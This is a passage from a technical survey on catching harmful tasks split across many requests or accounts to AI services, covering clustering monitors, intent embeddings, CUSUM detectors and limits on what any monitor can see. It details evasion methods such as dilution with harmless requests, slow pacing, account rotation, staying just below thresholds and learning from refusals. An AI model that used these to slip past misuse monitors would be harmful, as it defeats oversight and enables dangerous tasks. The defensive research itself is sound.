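The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the trained Llama-Guard-3-8B read the buffer, but from 0.71 to 0.86 when Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, read it. The larger model may have been better at recognising what the requests had in common, which matters more when they are shown together.

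Harmless requests can still push harmful ones out of a fixed-size buffer that keeps the highest scores. With an AUC of 0.76, a harmless request outscores a harmful one 24% of the time. If both kinds of score follow normal distributions with the same spread, a buffer of the top 30 would keep about 33% of harmful requests in a history of 400 requests, and about 8% in a history of 4,000. A window of the latest 30 would keep 7.5% and 0.75%, respectively. An attacker can therefore still hide harmful requests by padding the history with harmless ones, but needs much more padding against the buffer than against the window.

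Brown and colleagues found that padding considerably increased false alarms for every classifier they tried. At 90% recall, the buffer's precision stayed between 13% and 19% whether one in 10 or one in 4,000 of the attacker's requests was harmful, so more than four in five of its alarms were false. The precision of judging each request alone fell from 16% to almost zero as harmful requests became rarer.

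In a smaller test, *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) isolates the effect of choosing which messages to keep. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same histories from each session alone, from the full log of all sessions, and from a buffer of up to 50 messages that a ranking method had selected as the most surprising. The 26 attacks targeted companies' own AI agents over many sessions. In a second version, another model had reworded the sessions that looked suspicious on their own.

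| What the model read | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught, reworded | Harmless histories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 12 of 28 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
| Buffer of 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 28 |

The full log always fitted into the model's input, so the model missed attacks even when it had all the messages. A larger unit doesn't help if the model overlooks the relevant parts. But the comparison is rough, because the buffer came with its own instructions to the model and its lead on the reworded attacks was only six cases. The rewording also targeted the judge that saw one session at a time, so that judge was bound to do worse on those attacks.

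### Clustering requests across accounts

Account buffers rely on the attacker continuing to use one account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could rotate accounts but point out that each new account takes effort and may need its own payment method or identity check.

This cost did not deter three Chinese AI companies described in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 per account, to collect training data for their own models. The service faced the same problem of deciding which accounts' requests to group together. However, each answer was useful training data by itself, so these were not decomposition attacks.

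The account was both too narrow and too wide a unit for grouping requests in this case, because one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic linked accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing, internet addresses and other technical data. Some of its evidence came from other companies that had seen the same groups on their own services.

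*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown et al., May 2026) instead looks for connections between the contents of requests. It cites the state espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 as an example of the problem.

The team first built a test attack in which gpt-oss-120b, a weaker model with access to the full goal, sent GPT-5.2 agents in separate accounts narrow tasks worded as ordinary engineering work. On ten hard hacking exercises, the weaker model solved none alone and 37% with the agents' help. At modest false-alarm rates, a standard monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly all attacks split within a single conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

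Their stateful monitor takes the following steps for each new request:

1. A small language model rates the conversation's suspiciousness from 0 to 1.
2. A second model converts the conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. It adds the conversation to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
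4. It saves the conversation and its rating in the cluster's buffer and removes duplicates.
5. It calls a second judge if the conversation is fairly suspicious by itself, or if the cluster has accumulated enough suspicious conversations. For the latter, the cluster's highest ratings must add up to more than a threshold, and enough of them must exceed a minimum.
6. The second judge, also a language model, reads the new conversation alongside the most suspicious ones in the cluster and either allows or refuses the request.

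Suppose the service refuses a single conversation outright only at a rating of 0.9, and calls the second judge when a cluster's five highest ratings exceed 2.4 in total. Five conversations rated 0.5, on five different accounts, would add up to 2.5 and trigger a review. (These thresholds are invented.)

This total decides only which requests the second judge reads. It is not evidence in nats, because the five highest ratings in a cluster tend to rise as the cluster grows, even if everyone in it is honest. The second judge is instructed to treat repeated offensive steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session.

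Brown and colleagues compared the stateful monitor with a standard one on 50 attacks hidden in harmless traffic. Both monitors used the language model GPT-4.1 mini.

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the harmful traffic | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times | Stateful, stricter setting | 65.8% | 1.47% |
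| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

At the looser setting, clustering roughly halved the number of harmless conversations refused at the same recall. Brown and colleagues report that this advantage shrinks as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. It may therefore be smaller in the invented service, where ordinary accounts outnumber campaigns by about 10,000 to one, far more than in either test.

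The second and third measures in the table use different units. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests, so a campaign with several conversations gives the monitor several chances. Randomly refusing conversations at the 1.47% rate would catch about 7% of campaigns with five conversations. A single refusal also may not stop an attacker who can try again.

The stateful monitor also raised alarms sooner. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the study's measure of detection delay was 25.4 harmful turns at the looser setting, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Part of this gain comes from the stateful monitor's higher recall, because the measure counts a missed campaign as caught at the very end. A delay of 25 turns would still be too long for the short splits in most experiments.

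Step 3 keeps the system fast because comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. About 99% of requests had negligible extra delay, and the rest waited for the second judge.

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They could see its ratings and cluster assignments, and made more than 100,000 attempts across 1,159 user identities. They exposed a version of each grouping error. Differences in wording could split one campaign across neighbouring clusters, which delayed review. Ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms for later users.

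In response, Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to draw on several related clusters for each request, remove duplicates, and show the second judge only the most suspicious conversations.

In the exercise, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. Attackers reused variants of the same attempt under different identities, and the monitor refused harmful requests more often as these related attempts accumulated. Extra material within one conversation helped only at first. But people making thousands of attempts leave far more repeated evidence than an attacker who prepares elsewhere and sends each request once.

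### Linking requests by purpose

Clustering by content works poorly if the pieces of a task concern different subjects. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *TwinGate* by training a model to place requests with the same harmful purpose close together. Their system, also called TwinGate, uses no account names, internet addresses or session records, and searches for related requests across all the traffic it has stored.

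TwinGate computes two embeddings of each request. A standard model produces one that captures the literal meaning. A specially trained model produces the other, the intent vector z. For each piece i of a harmful task, training tries to minimise the average over its companion pieces p of

−ln( exp(zᵢ·zₚ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ / τ) ),

where j runs over all the other requests in the training batch and τ is a constant. This quantity is small when piece i lies closer to its companions than to anything else. Harmless requests appear only in the sum over j, so training pushes them away from harmful pieces without pulling them towards one another.

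The original harmful request also counts as a companion. Two pieces may have no obvious connection, but both are related to the original request, so drawing each of them towards it also brings them closer together. TwinGate performed much worse when trained without the original requests.

TwinGate first checks whether a new request has nearly the same literal meaning as an earlier one. If so, it repeats its decision on that request, which prevents it from treating common harmless questions as a coordinated attack. Otherwise, it blocks the new request if its intent vector is close enough to that of any earlier request. The first piece of an attack therefore passes on its own, but the second may be blocked.

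TwinGate caught more than 76% of harmful tasks it had not seen in training, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A task counted as caught if TwinGate blocked at least one piece of it. A monitor that used a language model to read a fixed window of recent requests had nearly 100 times as many false alarms at the same recall.

The team also tested what happened when TwinGate waited for more evidence before acting, using one split of each task.

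| Earlier related requests needed | Harmful tasks caught | Average position of the first blocked piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

The best setting acts on a single match, so it accumulates almost nothing. This suits short campaigns, but it depends on each match being strong evidence. One earlier request from a stranger can also get an honest user blocked.

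TwinGate's false-alarm rate is measured per request. In the invented service, a rate of 0.2% would mean about 40,000 wrongly blocked requests a day. If errors were independent, it would affect about 1% of harmless five-request conversations, which is similar to the clustering monitor's rate at its stricter setting. The two recall figures still don't show which design is better, because the designs were tested on completely different attacks and harmless traffic.

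TwinGate's test data may also have made the task easier. The harmful tasks came from public collections of openly harmful requests, and the harmless ones came from general collections with anything a safety classifier flagged as unsafe removed. A model could therefore do well partly by recognising sensitive subjects. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues re-tested TwinGate and an adaptation of the clustering monitor using matched benign requests. Neither offered useful protection at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

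TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests per second, so speed was not a problem. Memory is a tighter limit. One 40-gigabyte graphics processor could hold the vectors of about 6 million requests, or roughly seven hours of the invented service's traffic. An attacker could wait until the earlier pieces of a harmful task have been deleted from memory before sending the later ones.

TwinGate can merge similar old requests into one entry to make its memory last longer. Its performance held up well when the memory had room for only 25% of the requests, but fell noticeably at 15%. At 25%, a month of the invented service's traffic would take about 25 such processors for each of TwinGate's two databases. Keeping everyone's requests for that long would also raise privacy concerns.

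### What an attacker's requests have in common

Each way of grouping requests depends on a connection between them. An account buffer uses a registered identity. The clustering monitor uses similar content, which is plausible when several agents work on the same target and encounter the same files and software, but less plausible for a few questions from different fields. TwinGate uses learned associations between different-looking questions that tend to serve the same purpose.

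Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, assume instead that attackers have habits. Their system compares the order in which agents use tools, what they do after an error, and the spelling and punctuation of the prompts. It then scores each pair of sessions as

0.6 × similarity of tool use + 0.4 × similarity of writing style.

The score distinguished same-campaign pairs from other pairs with an AUC of 0.82, while language models judging the same pairs did little better than chance. The campaigns came from artificial attackers who planted malicious instructions for different agents in one organisation. The attackers repeated similar attacks, whereas the steps of a split task may need different tools and show fewer common habits.

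An AUC of 0.82 is also far too low to link accounts on a large service. With 1,000,000 accounts, there are about 500 billion pairs. Even if a method wrongly linked one pair in a million, each account would have one false link on average. With an average of two false links per account, placed at random, grouping all accounts connected by a chain of links would put about 80% of them in one group.

A service could monitor several units at once, such as conversations, accounts and clusters, and divide its allowance for false alarms among the monitors. If it divided the allowance evenly among five monitors, each would need a threshold ln 5 = 1.6 nats higher, which is the value of one flag in the invented service. The higher threshold is a small drawback if one of the five units fits the campaign.

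Which link works best depends on how many honest users share each one. Linking accounts by content works well when almost nobody else asks about the target, but badly for the three-piece task, where 100 campaigns spread over 300 accounts would share their subjects with about 30,000 honest accounts. Even a perfect cluster of everyone who asked for one of the pieces would contain about 100 honest accounts for each attacker's account.

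Technical links between accounts could provide much stronger evidence than shared subjects. Suppose each campaign's three accounts share a payment card, and an ordinary account has a one in a million chance of sharing a card with any other given account. Two such links provide about 27.6 nats of evidence, more than the 23 needed to pick out the right three accounts. If the attacker pays for each account with a different card, the service can compare only the subjects of requests, which thousands of honest users also ask about.

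## Attackers who adapt to the detector

The fifth premise of the argument for accumulation is that the attacker cannot easily remove the evidence. Paying for each account with a different card removes one piece of evidence linking the accounts. An attacker can also weaken the evidence within a single account by mixing in harmless requests or working slowly.

### Dilution

*Dilution* means mixing a campaign's requests with unrelated harmless ones. Suppose one request in ten from an account in the invented service belongs to a campaign. The classifier flags 10% of the campaign requests and 2% of the others, so the account's flag rate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. The average evidence per request falls from 0.084 nats to about 0.0015. Each campaign step now comes with nine harmless requests, so the ten requests together provide about 0.015 nats of evidence per step, roughly a sixth of the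 amount without dilution.

| Campaign's share of requests | Flag rate | Evidence per request | Evidence per campaign step | Average change per request in a CUSUM tuned to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 0.084 nats | 0.084 nats | +0.084 |
| 1 in 2 | 6% | 0.027 nats | 0.053 nats | +0.017 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.8% | 0.0015 nats | 0.015 nats | −0.038 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.08% | 0.000016 nats | 0.0016 nats | −0.050 |

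The evidence falls this steeply because a smaller gap between the flag rates means fewer extra flags and also makes each flag weaker evidence, since its likelihood ratio is closer to 1. Both effects are roughly proportional to the gap, so if p is the ordinary flag rate and δ is the gap, the average evidence per request is about δ² / (2p(1 − p)) when δ is small. Going from one campaign request in ten to one in a hundred cuts δ tenfold and the evidence per request about ninetyfold.

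For a seven-step campaign, one-in-ten dilution reduces the total evidence from 0.59 to 0.10 nats. At a false-positive rate of one ordinary account in 10,000, this lowers the maximum recall from about 10% to about 2%.

Longer campaigns are harder to dilute. If an attacker spreads k campaign steps among n requests, the total evidence is about 0.16k²/n nats, so hiding twice as many steps equally well takes four times as many requests. Keeping the total near 0.1 nats takes about 70 requests for a seven-step campaign and about 8,000 for a seventy-step one. Hidden radio messages follow the same rule. According to *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (2014), a sender can hide a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of a noisy channel, and somewhat more if the listener doesn't know when the message starts.

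A CUSUM tuned to the undiluted campaign falls well short of the ceiling. At one campaign request in ten, its sum drifts downward by 0.038 nats per request, so it is not expected to fire unless an unusual cluster of flags occurs. Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018), in *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, studied attackers who switch an attack on and off to keep such a sum low. They showed that the attack can be on for at most this share of the time:

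D₀ / (D₀ + D₁),

where D₁ is the evidence that an attacking step adds on average and D₀ is the amount that an ordinary step subtracts. In the invented service, this is 0.051 / (0.051 + 0.084), or 38%. An attacker can control the sum only on average, because individual flags are random. But Kurt and colleagues note that a strict limit on false alarms helps the attacker, since it requires a high threshold and leaves more room below it.

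### What retuning recovers

The service could instead tune a CUSUM to a flag rate of 2.8%. The table below shows roughly how many campaign steps each detector needs to raise an alarm, if each averages a million ordinary requests between false alarms.

| | Undiluted campaign | One request in ten |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM tuned to 10% | 120 steps | 5,000 steps |
| CUSUM tuned to 2.8% | 270 steps | 430 steps |

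Retuning the detector recovers most of the speed lost to dilution, but makes the undiluted campaign slower to catch. The service can avoid most of this slowdown by running both the original and retuned detectors. Raising each threshold by ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, keeps the combined number of false alarms about the same, and the detection delays become roughly 130 steps for the undiluted campaign and 480 for the diluted one.

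False alarms on honest users are a bigger problem. The retuned CUSUM tends to rise on any account with a flag rate above about 2.4%, and rates vary enough among ordinary users that some exceed this. Someone whose work draws flags 3% of the time would trigger an alarm after about 3,000 requests, or five months at 20 a day. The detector tuned to 10% would rarely raise an alarm on this person. Once dilution makes the campaign's effect smaller than the normal differences between users, retuning can't distinguish the campaign from honest use.

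Padding weakens the evidence from combinations of requests less than it weakens the evidence from flags. In the earlier example of a three-piece task, all three pieces stay in the account's history, but padding makes that history longer, so the monitor should compare it with ordinary histories of the same length. If a history ten times as long gives an ordinary user ten separate 1% chances of asking for each piece, about one such user in 1,100 will ask for all three. The evidence from the full set then falls from 13.8 to 7.0 nats, a loss of about half, while the flags lose more than four-fifths of theirs. The monitor still has to find the pieces among the padding, and the buffers that Brown and colleagues tested did this imperfectly.

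### Slow campaigns and limited memory

Waiting between requests helps an attacker if the service discounts or discards old evidence. Suppose stored evidence loses half its value every week, and the attacker sends one campaign step a week. If every step provides the same evidence, the total stays below twice the evidence from a single step (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), however long the campaign continues. If the service instead checks only the past month's requests, the attacker can leave more than a month between steps that would look suspicious together. Waiting doesn't lower a CUSUM, because the sum changes only when a request arrives.

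A longer memory catches slower campaigns but also collects more flags raised by chance. Seven campaign steps add an average of 0.56 flags to a window that contains them all. On an ordinary account, the number of flags typically varies by about 0.6 in a window of 20 requests, 2 in a window of 200, and 6 in a window of 2,000. The service must raise its threshold as the window grows, or accept more false alarms. A long memory therefore helps most with rare, informative events, such as a refused request for the whole harmful task, and least with counts of weak flags.

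If a detector keeps relearning what is normal for each account, an attacker who changes behaviour slowly enough can make the campaign part of the baseline. A fixed baseline prevents this, but Xie notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate when a system's inputs adapt to the system.

Sending requests more slowly delays the attacker. If the state-sponsored hackers described earlier had sent three requests a second, slowing to one a minute would have turned each minute of work into three hours. That delay matters for a large intrusion that has to finish before someone fixes the security hole, but it matters very little for a person with seven questions and no deadline.

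### Mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors

Computer security researchers faced the same problem more than twenty years ago. Some intrusion detectors learn which sequences of system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) occur in normal operation, and raise an alarm when they find unfamiliar ones. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, showed how an attacker could evade such detectors with a *mimicry attack*, a harmful sequence built entirely from familiar parts.

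Wagner and Soto tested whether an attack could evade pH, a detector that checked every run of six consecutive system calls. Their program searched for a way to pad a known attack with calls that had no useful effect, so that every run of six would match normal behaviour. The first search failed because some of the attack's calls never appeared in normal operation. Wagner and Soto then changed the attack to one that did similar harm without those calls. The program found a sequence of about 135 calls, eight of them from the attack, that would raise no alarm.

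The experiment covered one attack on one program. Wagner and Soto confirmed that a stricter version of the detector's rule would accept the sequence, but they didn't run the modified attack.

Mimicry should be easier with split tasks in one respect, because the pieces of a well-split task are already things that ordinary users ask for, which leaves the attacker fewer forbidden steps to replace. Padding costs more, however, because extra requests to an AI service take time and money, while extra system calls are practically free. A language model reading the history may also recognise padding as irrelevant, whereas pH had no information about what the calls were for.

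That lack of detail was one of pH's main weaknesses. It recorded that a program had opened a file but not which file, so it could not distinguish a harmless file from the list of passwords. Wagner and Soto recommended recording more about each call and keeping the description of normal behaviour as narrow as possible. A monitor that stores only flags also discards this kind of detail.

### Stateful defences of image classifiers

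Research on defending image classifiers is a closer comparison, because those defences also kept a history of requests. An *adversarial example* is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. An attacker who can't inspect the classifier can find one by submitting many slightly different versions of an image and checking the label each one gets.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduces a defence that looks for these near-duplicates. It converts each image to a list of numbers, compares it with the 50 most similar images from the same account, and bans the account if the average distance to them is too small. The threshold would flag 0.1% of a set of ordinary images.

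Chen and colleagues tried two standard attacks. Both still succeeded, but one triggered an average of 288 detections and the other 6,377. Since each detection means a banned account, they measured the defence by how many accounts an attacker would need. They then tried to beat the defence by disguising the images before submitting them. Their best disguise reduced detections to 97 and succeeded 76% of the time.

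They also calculated how much time or money an attacker with one account would need to avoid detection altogether, assuming the attacker knew when the next alarm was coming. If the service kept images for 100 hours, the attacker could wait for them to be deleted before each of the 97 detections, which would take over a year. If it kept the last 10,000 images instead, the attacker could displace them by submitting random ones, which would bring the total cost of the attack to about $1,500, compared with about $20 without the defence.

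These estimates depended on the best attack known at the time. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that defeated this defence and three later ones. The attacker learns from early rejections how similar two images can be, and adjusts how far apart later images are. Against each of the three defences that reject images, at least one version of the attack succeeded 99% of the time or more on every dataset, and the extra queries cost no more than about $18.

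Against the defence that bans accounts, Feng and colleagues found it easier to run ordinary attacks across several accounts. The most efficient attack needed only two accounts, but it aimed for any wrong label, which is easier than producing a specific one, as Chen and colleagues' best attack did. Attacks that aimed for a specific wrong label needed 18 to 21 accounts, still far fewer than 97.

Making one defence stricter by raising its similarity threshold increased its false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9% of images, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Combining two defences still let attacks succeed 63% to 95% of the time. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on how much such defences can detect and describe the trade-off between detection and false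 alarms as fundamental.

Attacks that work by repeatedly querying an image classifier usually need hundreds or thousands of queries about nearly the same picture. This makes them easier to detect than a harmful task split across requests to an AI service, which may need only a few requests on different subjects. But an attacker who learns from refusals must first receive some, and the service can treat those refusals as evidence if it can link them to the attacker's later requests.

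### Damage below the threshold

Engineers who protect power grids and factories often ask how much damage an attacker can do without being detected. An attacker who controls a sensor can send false readings, and a detector compares the readings with what a model of the equipment predicts. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes attacks that never trigger an alarm from "hidden" attacks, which trigger alarms only as often as normal operation does. Hidden attacks are less useful against an AI service that investigates every flagged account, because a single alarm could end the campaign.

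*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes the worst stealthy attack on a CUSUM, which pushes the sum up to the threshold and holds it there. It adds a second test that checks whether the errors in the readings still look random, so an attacker can no longer keep pushing the readings in one direction.

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, calculated the most damage an attacker can expect to do before an alarm. They assume that the attacker knows the limit on false alarms, and that the CUSUM is tuned to the exact strength of the attack. If h is the threshold and D is the average evidence per unit of time, then

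average time to a false alarm = (e^h − h − 1) / D,

detection delay = (e^(−h) + h − 1) / D.

Ramtin and colleagues define damage as the strength of the attack multiplied by the delay before detection. A strong attack is caught quickly, while a very weak one does little damage however long it lasts. If γ is the average time to a false alarm, damage is greatest when the attack's strength is proportional to 1/√γ, and the maximum damage grows in proportion to √γ. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer therefore increases the maximum damage tenfold.

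For the invented service, with a million requests between false alarms, these formulas give a maximum of about 1,300 campaign steps before an alarm. To reach that maximum, the attacker would have to limit campaign steps to about one in every 170 requests, which would take about 30 years at 20 requests a day. This limit doesn't stop an attacker who needs only seven steps, but it shows that a CUSUM can limit long campaigns even when the attacker knows how it works.

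*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) extended the analysis to separate observations, such as requests. Lorden's formula, in which the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, assumes that the attack stays the same when the service changes its false-alarm limit. If the attacker moves closer to normal behaviour as the limit becomes stricter, the delay can grow in proportion to γ itself.

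The damage also depends on the system under attack. Sui, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks*, worked out when a stealthy attack can make a control system unstable, and how far it can push the system otherwise. Some equipment returns to normal when an attacker pauses, but someone attacking an AI service keeps every answer, so even a strict monthly limit on harm only delays a split task.

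### Detection as a game

A detector's recall on a fixed collection of attacks can be misleading when attackers adapt to the detector. Three of the four image defences had stopped most standard attacks before Feng and colleagues adapted to them. In the table of two CUSUMs, the one tuned to 10% looks better if the service tests only undiluted campaigns, but far worse once the attacker can choose to dilute.

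*Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) treats the problem as a game between an attacker and the controller of a physical system. It first finds the worst stealthy attack against a known control policy, then designs a policy to reduce the risk from such attacks. A service could evaluate a misuse monitor in the same order:

1. Fix the false-alarm rate per account that it can afford.
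2. For each possible detector, find the attack that would do the most harm.
3. Choose the detector for which that harm is smallest.

*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) proposes comparing detectors by the damage attackers can do without being detected. For an AI service, that damage might be measured as the probability that an attacker finishes a dangerous task before the service intervenes, weighted by how dangerous the task is.

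The service should also measure how much harder evasion makes the attack. If only one request in ten serves the attack, the attacker has to send ten times as many requests, and slow pacing adds weeks or months. Disguising requests can reduce the quality of the answers, as it did for some of the image attacks, although splitting a task more finely did not reduce quality in the tests by Brown and colleagues. Adding $18 to the price of an attack provides little protection, but adding a year might prevent most attacks even if they all remain possible.

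The difficult step is finding the worst attack. Researchers can test only the attacks they think of, so they usually underestimate the remaining harm. Six people tried to defeat the clustering monitor described earlier, which was a better test than a fixed dataset. But surviving such a test is limited evidence of robustness, because the image defences had also survived their designers' attempts to break them.

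### Keeping the attacker uncertain

A service can make evasion riskier by choosing the threshold at random for each account, so that an attacker can't safely stop just below it. But this slows the detection of other attackers at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the service uses Ville's thresholds and assigns 8 nats to half its accounts and 12 to the other half. Most false alarms come from the lower threshold, and the total is the same as with a single threshold of about 8.7 nats. The average threshold is 10, so an ordinary undiluted campaign takes about 16 more requests to detect, on average, than with the single threshold. Random thresholds also don't help against an attacker whose evidence never gets near either threshold, and they treat honest users with identical histories differently.

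Feng and colleagues argue that if the service randomised its answers, an attacker could learn to recognise random answers by studying their distribution, and honest users would get unreliable results.

Defenders can also try to keep the detector secret. Wagner and Soto assumed that attackers would know how an intrusion detector works, because software installed at many sites is hard to keep secret. An AI company runs its monitor on its own computers, so it has a better chance of keeping the monitor secret. Chen and colleagues relied on keeping their image-comparison program secret. They estimated that each banned account would reveal roughly 5.6 bits of information about the program, so an attacker would probably need thousands of accounts to learn enough.

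Feng and colleagues discovered that the defence banned accounts without needing to copy that program. This took about 50 extra queries and one extra account, and they could then spread the attack over several accounts. Attackers can therefore exploit a detector's weaknesses even when its details are secret. Secrecy also makes independent testing harder. Wagner and Soto tested pH because it was the only working detector whose source code they could obtain. A service can reasonably keep its thresholds secret, but it should calculate the remaining harm as if attackers knew them.

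Finally, the service can delay bans so that attackers can't tell which request triggered them. Chen and colleagues suggest banning accounts only at preset points, such as when the number of queries reaches the next power of two. Each ban would reveal at most 4.4 bits of information, but an attacker could send up to twice as many queries before being stopped. If each point were instead set at a query count 10% higher than the last, a ban could reveal up to 6.7 bits, but the attacker could send at most 10% more queries.

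The second schedule starts at about 50 queries, so a seven-step campaign would end before the first possible ban. Even a short delay can be too long if the next answer completes a dangerous task. Delayed bans make more sense against misuse that continues for months, such as collecting training data through thousands of fraudulent accounts, because a few more answers add little harm.

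## What requests alone cannot reveal

An attacker who pads a campaign with harmless requests or works slowly weakens the evidence but still leaves some. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues examined an attacker who may leave none, because each request comes from a different account and honest users send the same requests. They proved that a service facing this attacker must either let most attacks through or refuse many honest requests, however good its monitor is.

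### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose three accounts with no visible connection each ask a service for one piece of a three-piece harmful task on the same afternoon. The accounts could belong to a single attacker who combines the answers, or to three strangers who each need one piece for honest work and never share the answers. The service's log would be the same in both cases, because the requests, accounts and times are identical.

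A monitor that decides from this log has to act the same way in both cases. It has the same information when the first request arrives, so it makes the same decision, and it then has the same history when the second and third arrive. If the monitor makes some decisions at random, the probabilities are the same. A monitor that refuses the third request 30% of the time when refusing would stop an attack will also refuse it 30% of the time when it comes from an honest stranger.

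The argument has four premises:

- The attacker can use accounts that the service cannot link to one another.
- The attacker combines the answers outside the service.
- Honest users also ask for each piece, and their requests look the same.
- The monitor has only the requests, the visible details of the accounts, the timing, and whatever it can calculate from these.

A perfect monitor would detect that the three pieces complete a harmful task, but it could not determine from the requests whether one person had received all three. Checking the model's draft answers or internal activity would not help, because the service computes both from the same requests. By the data-processing inequality, no such calculation can distinguish two situations that produce the same log.

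This argument alone shows only that the monitor can't be certain. Two worlds can produce the same log even if one is more likely than the other. If strangers almost never ask for these three pieces on the same afternoon, the log is strong evidence of an attacker. Sun and colleagues accept that timing, wording and account details can reveal such connections. To calculate how much protection is possible, they make the third premise stricter by assuming that, given everything the monitor has observed, the attacker's request for each piece is equally likely to be any of the requests for that piece.

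### The limit for a single attempt

Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces, and an attacker sends one request for each. During the campaign, honest users send four matching requests for the first piece, six for the second and ten for the third. For the first piece, the monitor can't distinguish the attacker's request from the other four. If it blocks one of the five at random, it has a one in five chance of stopping the attack and a four in five chance of refusing an honest user. Whatever rule it uses to choose among the five, it blocks on average four honest requests for every one of the attacker's.

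The ratios for the second and third pieces are six and ten. Since the attacker needs all three pieces, blocking requests for the first is enough to stop the task, and it blocks the fewest honest requests, four.

Suppose the service also protects a second task, whose cheapest piece attracts six honest requests. Stopping both tasks then costs 10 honest requests. In general, if D is the number of honest requests the service must block to stop every task, and B is the number it is willing to block on average, then

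attack success ≥ 1 − B/D,

where attack success is the success rate on the task that the service protects least well. If the service is willing to block two honest requests, attackers will succeed at least 80% of the time.

To derive the limit, let q be the higher of the two tasks' success rates. The monitor must stop each task at least 1 − q of the time. Doing so also stops at least 4(1 − q) honest requests for the first task and 6(1 − q) for the second, so B is at least 10(1 − q). Rearranging gives q ≥ 1 − B/10.

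The best monitor reaches this limit by making one random choice for each campaign. With B equal to 2, it has a 20% chance of blocking every request for the piece of each task that honest users request least, and otherwise it blocks nothing. A service that cares about attackers' average success rate can do slightly better by concentrating on tasks it can stop by blocking few honest requests. Blocking four honest requests would stop the first task every time and so halve the average, whereas protecting both tasks equally would stop only 40% of attacks.

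In the benchmark that Sun and colleagues built, stopping all 91 tasks means blocking 1,998 of the 11,393 matched benign requests (17.54%), even if a service blocks only the pieces of each task that match the fewest benign requests. A service that will block only 1% of the benign requests, or about 114, can't reduce attack success below 94%. Stopping only the quarter of tasks that require the least blocking of benign requests would still block 2.23% of them.

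### When honest users have established accounts

The limit changes if account histories help distinguish honest users from attackers. Suppose all the honest requests for each piece come from one established account, while the attacker always uses new accounts. The service can pick one piece of each task and block the first request for it from any unfamiliar account. Every attack then fails at the first attempt. The honest account is also unfamiliar at first, so the rule wrongly blocks one request per task before letting that account through, which makes 91 mistakes in 11,393 requests, or 0.80%.

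The requests are the same as before, so the drop from 17.54% to 0.80% comes entirely from the account histories. Real services probably fall between these two cases. Sun and colleagues tried 800 random ways of assigning the honest requests to accounts, allowing at most 1% of matched requests to be blocked. The median attack success rate was 80%, and 90% of the assignments gave a rate between 36% and 91%.

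These figures assume that the attacker gives up after one refusal. If blocked users can try again, honest newcomers will too, and a service that keeps refusing has to block each of them several times. Even for established accounts, the favourable case, a service that can block only 1% of matched requests would let through 37% of attacks if everyone could try twice, and 92% if everyone could try sixteen times.

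This effect depends partly on how the service counts its mistakes. If it counts honest people who never get an answer rather than refusals, retries don't increase the number of mistakes a consistent rule makes.

With each retry, the attacker also learns more about what the monitor allows, but the service doesn't learn whether a refusal stopped an attacker or an honest user. In one part of the experiment, two monitors held attack success to 9% and 0% on the first attempt. When the attacker could try a second time, about 99% of attacks succeeded against each monitor.

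### Testing monitors on matched requests

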